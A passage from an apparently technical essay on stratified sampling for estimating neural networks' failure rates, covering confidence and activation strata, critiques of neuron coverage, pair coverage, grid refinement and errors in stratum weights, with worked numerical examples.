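The networks trained on exchanged labels were confident in their wrong answers. They had learned to recognise an 8 and call it a 0, so their confidence could not be used to detect the errors. About a fifth of the digits belong to the two exchanged classes, which explains the accuracies just below 80%. Li and colleagues call the method fragile because a network that predicts poorly in its new setting also produces unreliable confidence values.

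Most of the damage came from the way they shared out the tests. Suppose confidence is useless, so that all three strata have the same within-stratum variance as the whole collection. The variance relative to simple random sampling is then the sum of each squared weight divided by that stratum's share of the tests:

0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25.

The three measured values average 3.34. Nearly all of this comes from the first term of the sum, which is for the stratum that holds 80% of the inputs and received 20% of the tests. With proportional allocation, the sum is exactly 1.

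Exchanged labels are a harsh test because they make a large group of errors confident by design. Milder versions of this problem seem likely in practice. In parts of Europe people write the digit 1 with a long upstroke, and a classifier trained on American handwriting might confidently read it as a 7. Confidence bands are a reasonable choice if the tester runs enough tests in the confident stratum. They can't be used directly with networks that output a quantity such as a steering angle, since these usually give no confidence score.

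Testers can also draw regions using measures other than confidence. The survey describes "surprise", which measures how much an input's neuron outputs differ from those of the training data. Testers divide the surprise values into equal buckets. Surprise has no upper limit, so a partition needs one more bucket for everything above the highest boundary.

### Ranges of neuron activation

Each neuron in a network outputs a number, called an activation, for every input. Software engineers have long measured how much of a program's code a test suite runs, and several groups have tried to adapt this measure to neurons. The earliest version, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test.

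Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, introduced a finer measure called k-multisection neuron coverage. It works as follows:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron.
2. Divide the range between them into k equal sections.
3. Run the tests and mark a section as covered if at least one test produces an activation inside it.
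4. Divide the number of covered sections by k times the number of neurons.

For example, if two neurons both ranged from 0 to 8 in training and k = 4, each section is 2 wide. Three tests produce activations of 1, 1.5 and 5 in the first neuron and 0.5, 3 and 7 in the second. They cover two sections of the first neuron and three of the second, so coverage is 5/8. Activations below 0 or above 8 fall in what Ma and colleagues call the corner-case region, which they measure separately.

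The sections of a single neuron, plus the zones above and below them, partition the input domain. Sections of different neurons overlap, because every input falls in one section or zone of each neuron. To get a partition from all the neurons together, the tester would have to treat each combination of sections or zones, one from each neuron, as a stratum. Ten neurons with 20 sections each already give 20¹⁰ (about 10 trillion) combinations of sections.

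Coverage also gives every section the same weight, whether half of all inputs reach it or one in a million. Li and colleagues show that maximising coverage is equivalent to making the sample match the operational data if every combination of sections is equally likely, which is far from true.

#### Whether coverage tracks failures

Ma and colleagues argued that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects, because coverage rose when they added adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. This happened with four attack methods on five networks.

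Evidence that failing inputs raise coverage does not show that inputs chosen to raise coverage will fail. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that adversarial examples lie throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures define, while natural inputs occupy very little of it. It concludes that earlier successes probably came from the search for adversarial examples rather than from coverage.

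Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising coverage produces more images that fool the network. They modified two standard attacks by adding a term that pushed the neurons towards equal activation, which raises coverage, and varied the term's strength. This produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for eight networks that classify digits, classify small photographs or steer a car. For each network, attack and coverage threshold, they calculated the correlation between a suite's coverage and the share of its images that fooled the network.

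Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more), both from the same ten-layer network under the same attack. A similar five-layer network had weakly negative correlations at the same settings. On average, the attack succeeded 65% of the time without the extra term and 35% with the term at its strongest.

Raising coverage also usually made the images less natural, and it could skew the mix of the network's answers. In one case, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 correctly classified pictures of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the altered pictures as an 8. Pictures of 8s already activate more neurons, so altering a picture so that the network classifies it as an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

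This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but it has two limits. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured coverage with a single threshold per neuron, not with k sections. Their extra term also competes with the attack for the same small changes to the image, so that competition, rather than coverage itself, may explain some of the fall in success.

Later work has mostly reached the same conclusion. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which Yan and colleagues generated tests to increase coverage and retrained networks on those tests. The networks' quality did not improve in line with coverage.

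Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended the question to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They compared several coverage measures on five models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and separated the coverage a failing input adds because it is new from the coverage it adds because it causes an error. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so nearly all of the increase came from novelty. Using coverage to guide test generation did produce slightly more adversarial inputs, 4.56% more according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction.

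Kim and colleagues object to the comparison itself. A suite of only unusual cases might find many failures and still have low coverage, because it leaves out ordinary ones. They also show that the answer depends on what counts as a fault. They made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a classifier and checked which test sets exposed them. The original CIFAR-10 test set exposed 44, and a set of pictures with small adversarial changes exposed 46, even though none of those changes had altered the original classifier's answers.

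#### Using activations to choose a sample

These studies all treat coverage as a score for a test suite. Stratified testing instead requires that inputs with different activations have different failure rates. Li and colleagues found that this holds well enough to be useful in a network's last hidden layer. They expected this layer to be more reliable than the network's confidence because engineers often keep it unchanged when they adapt a network to a new task, retraining only the output layer.

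One method divides each neuron's range into 20 sections and looks for a sample in which each section's share of the inputs is close to its share in the whole unlabelled collection. It compares the shares for each neuron separately and does not try to fill every combination of sections. The algorithm starts with 30 random inputs. It then draws 300 random groups of five, adds the group that brings the sample closest to the collection, and repeats this step until it has used up the labelling budget. The estimate is the plain average of the results on the sample.

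On the networks trained with correct labels, this method's variance was 0.588 to 0.708 times that of simple random sampling, which is worse than with confidence bands. On the networks with exchanged labels, the ratio was 0.380 to 0.499, compared with around 3 for confidence bands. The method also reduced the variance for steering angles (0.375 to 0.592) and for two large image classifiers (0.436 to 0.567). Overall, it needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling.

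Li and colleagues describe the estimate as unbiased, but their algorithm does not guarantee this. The estimate would be unbiased if the sample matched the collection in every combination of sections and were random within each combination. The algorithm matches only one neuron at a time, and it is more likely to select some inputs than others. Any resulting bias was evidently small in their experiments, because they measured the mean squared error, which includes bias. A tester using the method on a new network cannot check for bias this way, and the usual standard error formulas do not apply.

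### Text and other inputs without a volume

In the unit square, a tester can state that a stratum covers a quarter of the area and can draw points uniformly from it. Neither is possible with text of any length, because there are infinitely many possible messages and no probability distribution gives them all the same chance. Setting a maximum length makes the number finite but does not help much, because nearly all the possible messages are gibberish, just as nearly all possible pictures are noise.

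The stratified estimator requires the probability of each stratum and a way to draw random inputs from it, but not its volume. For text, a tester can get both from a finite pool of recorded messages or from a program that generates prompts.

Suppose the post office adds an assistant that answers customers' questions in writing, and has a record of the 200,000 messages it received in September. The strata and numbers below are invented.

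| Stratum | Messages | Weight W_h |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 24,000 | 0.12 |
| Tracking a parcel | 110,000 | 0.55 |
| Prices | 50,000 | 0.25 |
| Everything else | 16,000 | 0.08 |

Topics, unlike grid cells, can overlap. "My parcel is lost and I want my money back" is about tracking and is also a complaint. The tester can make the strata exclusive by checking them in a fixed order and assigning each message to the first one that fits. Under the order in the table, this message counts as a complaint. A keyword rule or another language model can sort the messages, as long as the same one sorts both the tests and the pool.

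"Everything else" is a catch-all stratum for messages without a named topic, and without it the strata would not be a partition. It includes empty messages, unexpected languages and pasted computer code. Its failure rate may be hard to estimate because its contents have little in common, but it still needs tests. If the tester leaves it out and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, the estimate describes only the 92% of messages with a named topic and omits the 8% that the assistant may well handle worst.

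Sorting tests by topic and counting them also shows directly which topics a test suite has missed, without access to the model's neurons. Neuron coverage can detect these gaps only indirectly. Ren and colleagues found that coverage of language models rose with the variety of categories in a test suite in 30 of 33 configurations.

When the tests are drawn at random from each stratum of the pool, the weighted average estimates the assistant's failure rate on those 200,000 messages. Applying it to October assumes that October's messages will be similar. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same message well once and badly the next time. For these models, the weighted average estimates the failure rate across both messages and possible answers, provided each test uses a newly generated answer.

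A prompt generator is useful before launch, when there are no customer messages yet. It might fill in templates, such as "Where is the parcel I sent from [town] on [date]?", or use a language model to write questions on a given topic. The tester chooses how often each topic occurs, and the estimated failure rate applies to prompts generated at those frequencies. Real customers misspell town names and leave out the date, so the failure rate on their messages may be quite different.

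After launch, the tester can estimate each region's weight from real messages and keep using generated prompts for the tests. This still assumes that the network fails as often on generated questions about tracking as on real ones. A generator also cannot supply a random sample of the "everything else" region, because nobody can write a template for messages they have not thought of, so the tests for that region have to come from the recorded messages.

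## How small the regions should be

With any method of drawing strata, the tester must choose how many to draw. A grid can have 10 divisions per side or 100, a clustering algorithm takes the number of clusters as an input, and strata defined by attributes can always be split by another attribute. Smaller strata are more uniform, which lowers the variance of the estimate. But the same number of tests then has to cover more strata, so the tester learns less about each one.

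### What a split gains and what it costs

The smudged pictures at the post office have a weight of 0.08 and a failure rate of 5%. Suppose the tester splits them into lightly smudged pictures (weight 0.06, failure rate 1%) and heavily smudged ones (weight 0.02, failure rate 17%). Together they still contribute 0.0040 to p, but their contribution to the within-stratum variance falls from 0.0038 to 0.0034, which lowers the variance of the whole estimate by less than 4%. With known weights and proportional allocation, a split can never raise the variance, because the identity that separates within-stratum from between-stratum variance also applies inside a single stratum.

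The 80 tests of smudged pictures now divide into 60 and 20. With 20 tests, the standard error of the failure rate for heavily smudged pictures is 8.4 percentage points, half the rate. With all 80 tests, the standard error for smudged pictures as a group was 2.4 points. The larger error matters to an engineer who wants to know whether heavy smudges are a problem, but not to someone who only wants p.

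The weights also become less certain as the strata get smaller. If the tester estimates them by sorting 10,000 unlabelled scans, about 800 will be smudged, give or take 27, an error of 3.4%. About 200 will be heavily smudged, give or take 14, an error of 7%. A stratum with a true weight of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of the scans, and the tester would then give it a weight of zero.

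Every stratum also needs at least one test, so n tests allow at most n strata. If the weights are unequal, proportional allocation can give a stratum less than one test even when there are fewer than n strata. With 1,000 tests, a stratum of weight 0.0005 gets half a test, so the tester has to round up, merge it with a neighbour or leave it untested.

### One random test in each cell

The most that refinement can achieve is easiest to see at this limit, with n cells of equal weight and one random test in each. Assume that the inputs are spread uniformly over a unit cube in d dimensions, so that n equal cells each have weight 1/n. The estimate is the plain share of failures, and its variance is

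Var = (1/n²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i),

where p_i is the failure rate in cell i.

A cell entirely inside the failing region has p_i = 1 and a cell entirely outside it has p_i = 0, so neither adds any variance. Only cells crossed by the region's boundary add variance, and each adds at most 1/4 to the sum. If the boundary crosses b cells, the variance is therefore at most b/(4n²).

As the grid gets finer, the number of cells the boundary crosses, b, grows more slowly than the total number of cells, n. In a square, doubling the number of divisions per side gives four times as many cells, but a curve crosses only about twice as many, so b grows like √n. In d dimensions the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, and b grows like n^(1−1/d). Dividing b by n² gives a variance that falls as n^(−1−1/d), compared with n^(−1) for simple random sampling.

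He and Zhu (2017), in *Asymptotic Normality of Extensible Grid Sampling*, prove this growth rate for any region whose boundary has a finite surface area, which includes every convex region. They thicken the boundary by about one cell width on each side, forming a layer that contains all the crossed cells. The layer's volume is roughly its thickness times the surface area, and dividing that volume by the volume of one cell gives an upper bound on b.

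*Expected star discrepancy based on stratified sampling* (2025) uses the same decomposition for rectangular regions and concludes that stratifying strictly reduces the variance. It gives a region made up of whole cells as the only exception, but this must be a mistake, because the stratified variance is then zero. Stratifying leaves the variance unchanged when every cell has the same failure rate, for example when the tester cuts a square into horizontal strips and the network fails on the left half of the square.

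Suppose a network takes points in the unit square and fails inside a disc of area 0.05 (radius 0.126). The disc's edge crosses about 100 of the 10,000 cells in a 100 × 100 grid, so the variance is at most 100/(4 × 10⁸) and the standard error at most 0.0005. Simple random sampling with 10,000 tests has a standard error of 0.0022 and would need about 190,000 tests to reach 0.0005.

| Grid | Tests | Cells crossed | Standard error, one test per cell | Standard error, random sampling |
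|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | about 10 | at most 0.016 | 0.022 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | about 100 | at most 0.0005 | 0.0022 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | at most 0.000016 | 0.00022 |

The tester cannot calculate these limits from the results, because one test per cell is not enough to estimate the variance. Using half as many cells with two tests in each makes an estimate possible. In two dimensions, this raises the limit on the standard error by only about 19%, and the increase gets smaller as the number of dimensions grows.

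Experiments agree with the predicted rate. *Consequences Of Stratified Sampling In Graphics* (Mitchell, 1996) estimates the average brightness of one pixel in a computer-generated image, where the edge of an object corresponds to the boundary of the failing region. Mitchell divided each pixel into a grid with one random sample per cell, repeated the estimate 50 times at each of several grid sizes, and fitted the rate at which the variance fell. In pixels containing a few edges, the variance fell roughly as n^(−1.5), as the formula predicts for two dimensions. A four-dimensional problem with a sharp boundary should give n^(−1.25), and Mitchell measured n^(−1.23).

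*Stratified Monte Carlo simulation of Markov chains* (Fakhereddine, El Haddad and Lécot, 2016) reports similar rates for estimates of financial option prices. With stratified samples, the variance fell as n^(−1.51) in two dimensions and n^(−1.40) in three, where the formula gives exponents of −1.5 and −1.33. With ordinary random sampling, the variance fell at close to n^(−1) in both cases.

### Why the gain disappears for images

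Compared with random sampling, one test per cell multiplies the variance by an extra factor of n^(−1/d), apart from a constant. For a million tests, the factor is:

| Input dimensions, d | Extra factor, n^(−1/d) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.87 |
| 784 | 0.98 |

For a 28 × 28 picture there is practically no gain. Reducing the factor to 0.1 takes 10^d tests, as many as a grid with 10 divisions per dimension, which is too many to run.

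A regular grid in 784 dimensions cannot have as few as a million cells, since halving every dimension already produces 2⁷⁸⁴. He and Zhu avoid this limit with a Hilbert curve, a continuous path that passes through every point of the cube. Cutting the path into n equal lengths divides the cube into n pieces of equal volume, and n can be any power of 2. This makes a million strata possible, but the variance still falls at the same rate.

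The derivation also assumes that the boundary is smooth enough. Fakhereddine and colleagues warn that an irregular boundary can cancel the gain, and Mitchell found that in some pixels with complex contents, the variance fell only about as fast as with random sampling. In high dimensions, the strata would probably have to be very small. In Gilmer and colleagues' two-sphere experiment, a stratum containing just two of 10,000 random points would be several times wider than the distance from a typical point to the nearest error found.

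### Stratifying on a few directions

Testers can still stratify on a few quantities and sample the rest at random. *The Problem of Dimensionality in Stratified Sampling* (R. C. H. Cheng and Davenport, 1989) reduces the number of dimensions with "shadow response variables", which resemble the control variables that statisticians use to reduce variance. In two detailed examples, this lowered the variance by 10% to 90%. Stratifying by a network's confidence is similar, since it replaces 784 pixels with one number that should be related to failure.

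When strata are based on only a few quantities, making them smaller can reduce the variance only to a certain level for a given n. Suppose the post office gives each picture a smudge score x, and let p(x) be the failure rate among pictures with that score. Narrower bands of x make p(x) more nearly constant within each band. But if 17% of pictures with the same score fail because of differences in handwriting, dividing x further can't separate them from the other 83%. As the bands shrink under proportional allocation, n times the variance approaches the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)).

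Carpentier and Munos (2012), in *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples*, work out how many strata to use in this situation. Their algorithm learns each stratum's standard deviation during sampling and sends more samples to the strata that vary most. With H strata in d stratified directions, two kinds of excess variance pull against each other:

- Variation that finer strata would have removed adds an amount of order H^(−α/d)/n. The exponent α is at most 1 and describes how smoothly the average result and the noise change with x.
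- Errors in the learned standard deviations misdirect some of the samples, which adds an amount of order H^(1/3)/n^(4/3).

More strata reduce the first amount and increase the second. The two are equal when

H = n^(d/(d+3α)).

For 1,000 tests and α = 1, the formula gives about 6 strata in one direction, 16 in two directions and 75 in five. These numbers are only a rough guide because the formula leaves out constants and logarithms, but a tester who adapts the allocation should probably use far fewer strata than tests. Proportional allocation doesn't require learning standard deviations, so the number of strata is limited instead by the weights and the need for at least two tests per stratum.

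Carpentier and Munos tried different numbers of strata when estimating the price of an option that depended on a simulated random path with 16 steps. They stratified only on where the path ended. The mean squared error fell and then rose as they added strata, and the best number of strata was larger with 2,000 samples than with 200. They note that people who price options commonly stratify in only one to five directions.

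One rule for image classifiers bases the size of a region on the distance between images with different correct labels. Proving a property for every input in a region requires a size that depends on how fast the network's output can change.

### Combinations of attributes

Named attributes have the same problem as grids. Cheng and Yan point out that a description of driving conditions can easily have 50 attributes. If each has only two values, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations, and nearly all will go untested.

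A common compromise is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. With 50 two-valued attributes, there are 1,225 pairs of attributes and four combinations of values for each, which makes 4,900 value pairs. Each test covers 1,225 of them because it has a value for every attribute.

Nine tests are enough to cover all 4,900 pairs. In the first test, every attribute is "no", which covers "no, no" for every pair of attributes. In the other eight, each attribute is "yes" in exactly five tests, and no two attributes have the same five. This is possible for 50 attributes because there are 56 ways to choose five tests out of eight. Two different sets of five always overlap, and each contains a test that the other lacks, so these eight tests cover "yes, yes", "yes, no" and "no, yes" for every pair of attributes.

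#### Quantitative k-projection coverage

Cheng and colleagues generalised this idea in 2018 to any number k of attributes at a time, and allowed some values to require more data than others. Their measure, quantitative k-projection coverage, works as follows:

1. Take every set of k attributes in turn and ignore the rest.
2. For each possible combination of values in the set, multiply the importance weights of those values. The product is the number of data points required.
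3. Count the data points with that combination, but stop counting at the required number.
4. Add up all the counts and divide by the total number required.

In their 27-cell example, three attributes can each be 0, 1 or 2. Suppose there are six data points: three at (2, 0, 2), two at (1, 1, 1) and one at (0, 2, 0). Every importance weight is 2.

Coverage of the same six data points depends heavily on k. For k = 1, each value requires two data points, so the three attributes require 18 in total. Each attribute has three data points with one value, two with another and one with the third. Only two of the first three count, so each attribute contributes 5 and coverage is 15/18, or 83%. For k = 2, each of the 27 value pairs requires four data points. All six data points count for each pair of attributes, so coverage is 18/108, or 17%. For k = 3, each of the 27 full combinations requires eight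 data points, so coverage is 6/216, or 3%.

If m attributes have at most v values each and no importance weight exceeds β, full coverage needs at most C(m, k) · v^k · β^k data points, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes out of m. For a fixed k this is a polynomial in m, while the number of full combinations grows exponentially. With 20 attributes of three values and all importance weights equal to 1, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations, 1,710 value pairs and 30,780 value triples. (Cheng and colleagues print 10,260 for the triples, which leaves out a factor of three.)

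Rules that exclude impossible combinations make coverage harder to compute. To find the exact coverage of full combinations, a program has to count the combinations the rules allow, which is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. For k-projection coverage, it only has to check whether each small combination can occur, by solving one satisfiability problem for each. Cheng and colleagues place this task in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. Without rules, k-projection coverage can be computed in polynomial time.

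For k = 1 without rules, a simple algorithm finds the smallest set of additional tests in polynomial time. For k = 3, even deciding whether a single new test could raise coverage by a given amount is NP-hard. Cheng and colleagues therefore express the choice of the next test as an integer program and use a standard solver.

A small driving example illustrates this. It has six attributes: weather (three kinds), straight or curved road, one or two lanes, the car's own lane, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming vehicle. A car can't drive in the second lane of a one-lane road, which leaves 72 possible combinations and 69 possible pairs of values. Starting from five images, the tool generated six more to cover all 69 pairs, but at least 61 of the 72 combinations still had no image.

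#### Why pair coverage does not give a weighted estimate

Value pairs overlap, so they are not strata. Every input belongs to one value pair for each pair of attributes, so with 50 attributes it belongs to 1,225 of them. The probabilities of all the value pairs therefore add up to 1,225 instead of 1, and a weighted sum over them would count the same failure many times.

Using the full combinations as strata does not help either, because the covering tests leave most of them empty. Suppose a road can be wet or dry, the time can be day or night, and the car can be on a motorway or not, with all eight combinations equally common. These four tests cover every value pair:

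- dry, day, not a motorway
- dry, night, motorway
- wet, day, motorway
- wet, night, not a motorway

If the network fails only on a wet motorway at night, its failure rate is 1/8, but all four tests pass. Running each test a thousand times with fresh images will not change that, because none of the four covers the failing combination.

Random selection can restore an unbiased estimate. The other four combinations also cover every value pair, so the tester can toss a coin to decide which set of four to run. Each combination then has a one-half chance of being selected, so the Horvitz-Thompson estimator doubles the weight of each failure. The estimate is 0 half the time and 1/4 the other half, which averages to the correct 1/8. It is very imprecise, and pair coverage without the coin toss would not have made it unbiased.

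Survey statisticians face the same difficulty when they stratify by several criteria at once. *Multi-Way Survey Stratification and Sampling* (Winkler, 2001) describes designs that gain precision from each criterion without sampling from every combination. It also solves a special case that Neyman posed in 1934.

Pair coverage is still useful for finding faults. If a network always fails on wet roads at night, any set of tests that covers all value pairs will include a failure.

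### Splitting a stratum when its tests disagree

A tester can start with large regions and divide them only where necessary, instead of choosing their size in advance. In Cheng and Yan's "believed equivalence", for example, the tester splits a region once its test results disagree.

A split can add a new attribute, such as snow, or divide one value of an existing attribute into two, such as "vehicle ahead" into "white vehicle ahead" and "other vehicle ahead". Dividing a value only works if it separates the new test from the earlier tests that conflict with it.

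After a split, the tests may no longer cover every value pair, but restoring coverage takes few extra tests. With 50 yes/no attributes, a newly created value must appear with both values of each of the other 49, which makes 98 pairs. The test that caused the split covers 49 of these. One more test, which keeps the new value and flips the other 49 attributes, covers the rest.

For networks whose inputs are real numbers, Cheng and Yan automated the division into regions. Each input starts with a single interval covering its whole range. When a new test gives a different result from an earlier one in the same region, the program finds the nearest earlier tests and moves the new test point towards each of them in small steps until the result changes. It uses the shortest distance moved to place a cut in one input's range. If every possible cut would leave too narrow an interval, it gives a warning.

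They tried this on a network with six inputs that steers a car to keep it in its lane. They sorted its output into five classes, from strong left to strong right, and treated a region as uniform if all the tests in it gave the same class, whether or not that class was correct.

| Tests so far | Intervals for the six inputs | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 28, 14, 13, 5, 2, 1 | 50,960 |
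| 40,000 | 39, 21, 18, 13, 12, 3 | about 6.9 million |
| 80,000 | 41, 22, 18, 15, 16, 3 | about 11.7 million |

Cheng and Yan observe that the number of cuts grew slowly after 40,000 tests, and attribute this to most new tests agreeing with the existing ones. That agreement is less reassuring given the number of regions, which the last column gives as the product of the six interval counts. At the end there were about 146 regions for every test, so at least 99% of the regions were empty, and a test that lands in an empty region can't be compared with an earlier result there. A second network, which controls a car's speed, ended with 307, 70 and 5 intervals for its three varying inputs after 10,000 tests, giving 107,450 regions, again far more than the number of tests.

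The regions also depended on the order in which the program looked for cuts, which was fixed but arbitrary. The program started with the car's sideways velocity. When Cheng and Yan reversed the order, that input had one interval after the first 1,000 tests instead of 28. The intervals therefore may not show what the network is sensitive to.

#### What this does to the estimate

Suppose the tester compares passes and failures instead of steering classes, and keeps splitting until all the tests in each stratum have the same result. The observed failure rate in each stratum is then 0 or 1, so the estimated variance is zero whatever the network does, because of how the tester chose the strata.

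The true variance may even have increased. Suppose the post office's smudged pictures have smudge scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the network fails on 5% of them regardless of the score. The tester draws 80 pictures at random, places a cut halfway between each neighbouring pass and failure, and estimates the failure rate as the total length of the failing intervals. This estimate is still about right on average, but its variance is roughly 1.5 times that of the share of the 80 pictures that fail, because the gaps between random scores are uneven. The standard error for this stratum rises from 2.4 to about 3.0 percentage points, while the formula gives zero.

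If the tester instead draws each cut tightly around a failure, the estimate also becomes biased downwards.

Estimating the new strata's failure rates from a fresh batch of random tests avoids both problems. The first batch still gives an unbiased estimate under the original strata. The two estimates are uncorrelated, so the tester can average them, provided they chose the weights before the first results came in.

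A tester can refine strata during a single run under stricter rules. In *Toward Optimal Stratification for Stratified Monte-Carlo Integration*, Carpentier and Munos (2013) allow only strata from a tree fixed in advance, in which each split divides a stratum into two of equal weight. Their algorithm compares the two halves only after both have received a minimum number of samples. They prove that it does as well, up to a constant factor, as their earlier algorithm would have done on any fixed partition from the tree. The proof concerns the "pseudo-risk", the usual variance formula evaluated with the final strata and sample sizes. As they explain in their 2012 paper, the pseudo-risk generally differs from the true mean squared error when the sample sizes depend on the results. A tester also cannot use it as a standard error, because it depends on the strata's true variances, which the tester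 does not know.

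## Where the weights come from and what errors in them do

Every stratum needs a weight. The true weights depend on inputs that the network mostly hasn't received yet, so testers estimate them from past use, a model of future use, or someone's opinion.

### Sources of weights

The most direct source of weights is a log of real inputs. If the post office keeps 10,000 scans and 200 of them have a postmark over the digits, the postmarked stratum gets a weight of 0.02. But a log contains only past inputs, and often only some of those. Scans from September, for example, include no Christmas cards. For language models, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that records of use may hold few examples of important tasks, and that the recorded feedback may be selective.

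A tester can also fit a smooth probability density to the logged inputs, for example by kernel density estimation, and integrate it over each stratum. This gives some weight even to strata that contain no logged inputs. That weight depends on how strongly the tester smooths the data. Dong and colleagues count learning a profile from sparse, high-dimensional data among the inherent difficulties of assessing these networks.

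If there is no log, a simulator can supply the weights. Its settings fix how often each scenario occurs, so the weights are exact for the simulated world, but someone had to choose those settings. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) starts from a probabilistic model of the conditions a system will work in, and calls for tests to include critical and normal situations in proportion to how often they occur. A weighted estimate allows extra tests in a condition such as fog, but the tester still has to know how common it is.

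Before a product's release, expert judgement may be the only source of weights. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) suggests getting a rough profile from similar software and market research, and says an exact one is difficult or impossible to know at that stage. Rare conditions are probably the hardest to judge. A postal worker may know that postmarks seldom cover the digits, but not whether this happens to 2% of letters or 4%.

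Training sets are a poor source of weights, although they are often the largest collection of data available. Dong and colleagues note that developers normally collect training data in a balanced way, because they want the network to do well on every category and may not know how people will use it. A digit classifier's training set, for example, might contain equal numbers of all ten digits. If the network misreads 6% of 7s and 1% of every other digit, its failure rate on that balanced mix is 1.5%. In a district where all five-digit postcodes begin with 77 and the other three digits are evenly spread, 46% of the digits are 7s and the failure rate is 3.3%.

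Dong and colleagues propose building a separate "operational dataset" from earlier products' data, rescaled by experts and supplemented by simulation.

### The bias from wrong weights

Write Ŵ_h for the weight the tester uses and W_h for the true one. With random tests in every stratum, the estimate averages out to Σ Ŵ_h p_h, while the true failure rate is Σ W_h p_h. The bias is therefore

Σ (Ŵ_h − W_h) p_h.

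The number of tests does not appear in this formula, so running more of them cannot reduce the bias.

In the four-stratum example, the tester gives clear, faint, smudged and postmarked pictures weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. Their failure rates are 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30. Suppose 4% of the mail is really postmarked and only 68% is clear. The tester's estimate still averages 0.0127, but the true failure rate is higher by 0.02 × (0.30 − 0.001), or about 0.0060, which makes it about 0.0187.

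| Tests | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0033 | −0.0060 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | −0.0060 |
| 100,000 | 0.0003 | −0.0060 |

Beyond about 300 tests, the bias is larger than the standard error. With 10,000 tests, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.0107 to 0.0147 and exclude the true rate. A simple random sample of 1,000 current letters needs no weights and would have a typical error of 0.0043, while 1,000 stratified tests with these wrong weights would have a typical error of 0.0068.

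Both sets of weights sum to 1, so subtracting p from every p_h leaves the bias unchanged:

Σ (Ŵ_h − W_h)(p_h − p).

If every stratum has the same failure rate, wrong weights do no harm, but stratifying doesn't help either. The more the failure rates differ, the more stratifying with good weights can help, and the more harm wrong weights can do.

Random errors in counting are usually small. If the weights come from M logged inputs drawn at random from current use, they add a variance of (1/M) Σ W_h (p_h − p)² to the estimate. For 10,000 scans this is a standard error of 0.0004, far below the 0.0033 from the 1,000 tests. With 100 scans it would be 0.0043. A larger log reduces this error, but not the error from using a log from the wrong month.

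Studies of conventional software differ on how much profile errors matter, according to a review in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020). Musa found that in 99.4% of the configurations he studied, the error in the estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile. Chen and colleagues found that the error in the estimate grew linearly with the error in the profile. Both findings fit the formula, in which the bias is the misplaced weight multiplied by a factor that depends on how much the strata's failure rates differ. In the post office example the factor is only 0.3, but the true failure rate is still almost 50% higher than the estimate.

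### Reusing results for a new deployment

If the failure rate within each stratum stays the same, old results can be reweighted for a new deployment without new tests, as with the second post office earlier. In an example from Pietrantuono and colleagues, a web service receives five classes of request. Swapping the weights of the least reliable class (0.10) and the most reliable class (0.40) raises the estimated failure rate from 0.0026 to 0.0052 on the same test results.

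The same calculation applies to a language model's benchmark scores. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions are 90% the first kind and 10% the second could expect 87% accuracy, and someone with the opposite mix could expect 59%.

Reweighted results are less precise than they look. The second post office had weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 and a failure rate of 0.0385. Estimating that rate from the first office's 700, 200, 80 and 20 tests gives a standard error of 0.0108, and about 90% of the variance comes from the 20 postmarked pictures. A new proportional sample of 1,000 pictures would have a standard error of 0.0054, so the old results are about as precise as 250 new tests. Adding 60 postmarked pictures to the old results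 would lower the standard error to 0.0061.

Methods that weight each labelled input separately can have the same difficulty, because a few inputs may end up with most of the weight. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) limits this by keeping the reweighted data close to the original distribution while matching chosen statistics of the new distribution.

### When inputs change inside a stratum

Pietrantuono and colleagues state openly that they assume a change of profile affects only the weights, and that assumptions of this kind are often made for convenience. Without it, the change in the failure rate has two parts. If the new weights and failure rates are W′_h and p′_h, then

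p′ − p = Σ (W′_h − W_h) p_h + Σ W′_h (p′_h − p_h).

Reweighting accounts for the first sum and misses the second.

Suppose the smudged stratum keeps its weight of 0.08, but three quarters of its pictures are now heavily smudged instead of one quarter. With failure rates of 17% for heavy smudges and 1% for light ones, the stratum's failure rate rises from 5% to 13%, and the overall rate from 0.0127 to 0.0191. This shift can't be detected from the four weights, because they haven't changed. If light and heavy smudges were separate strata, the shift would change their weights, and reweighting would give the correct overall rate. Smaller strata therefore make stored results easier to reuse, though each stratum's failure rate is then estimated from fewer tests.

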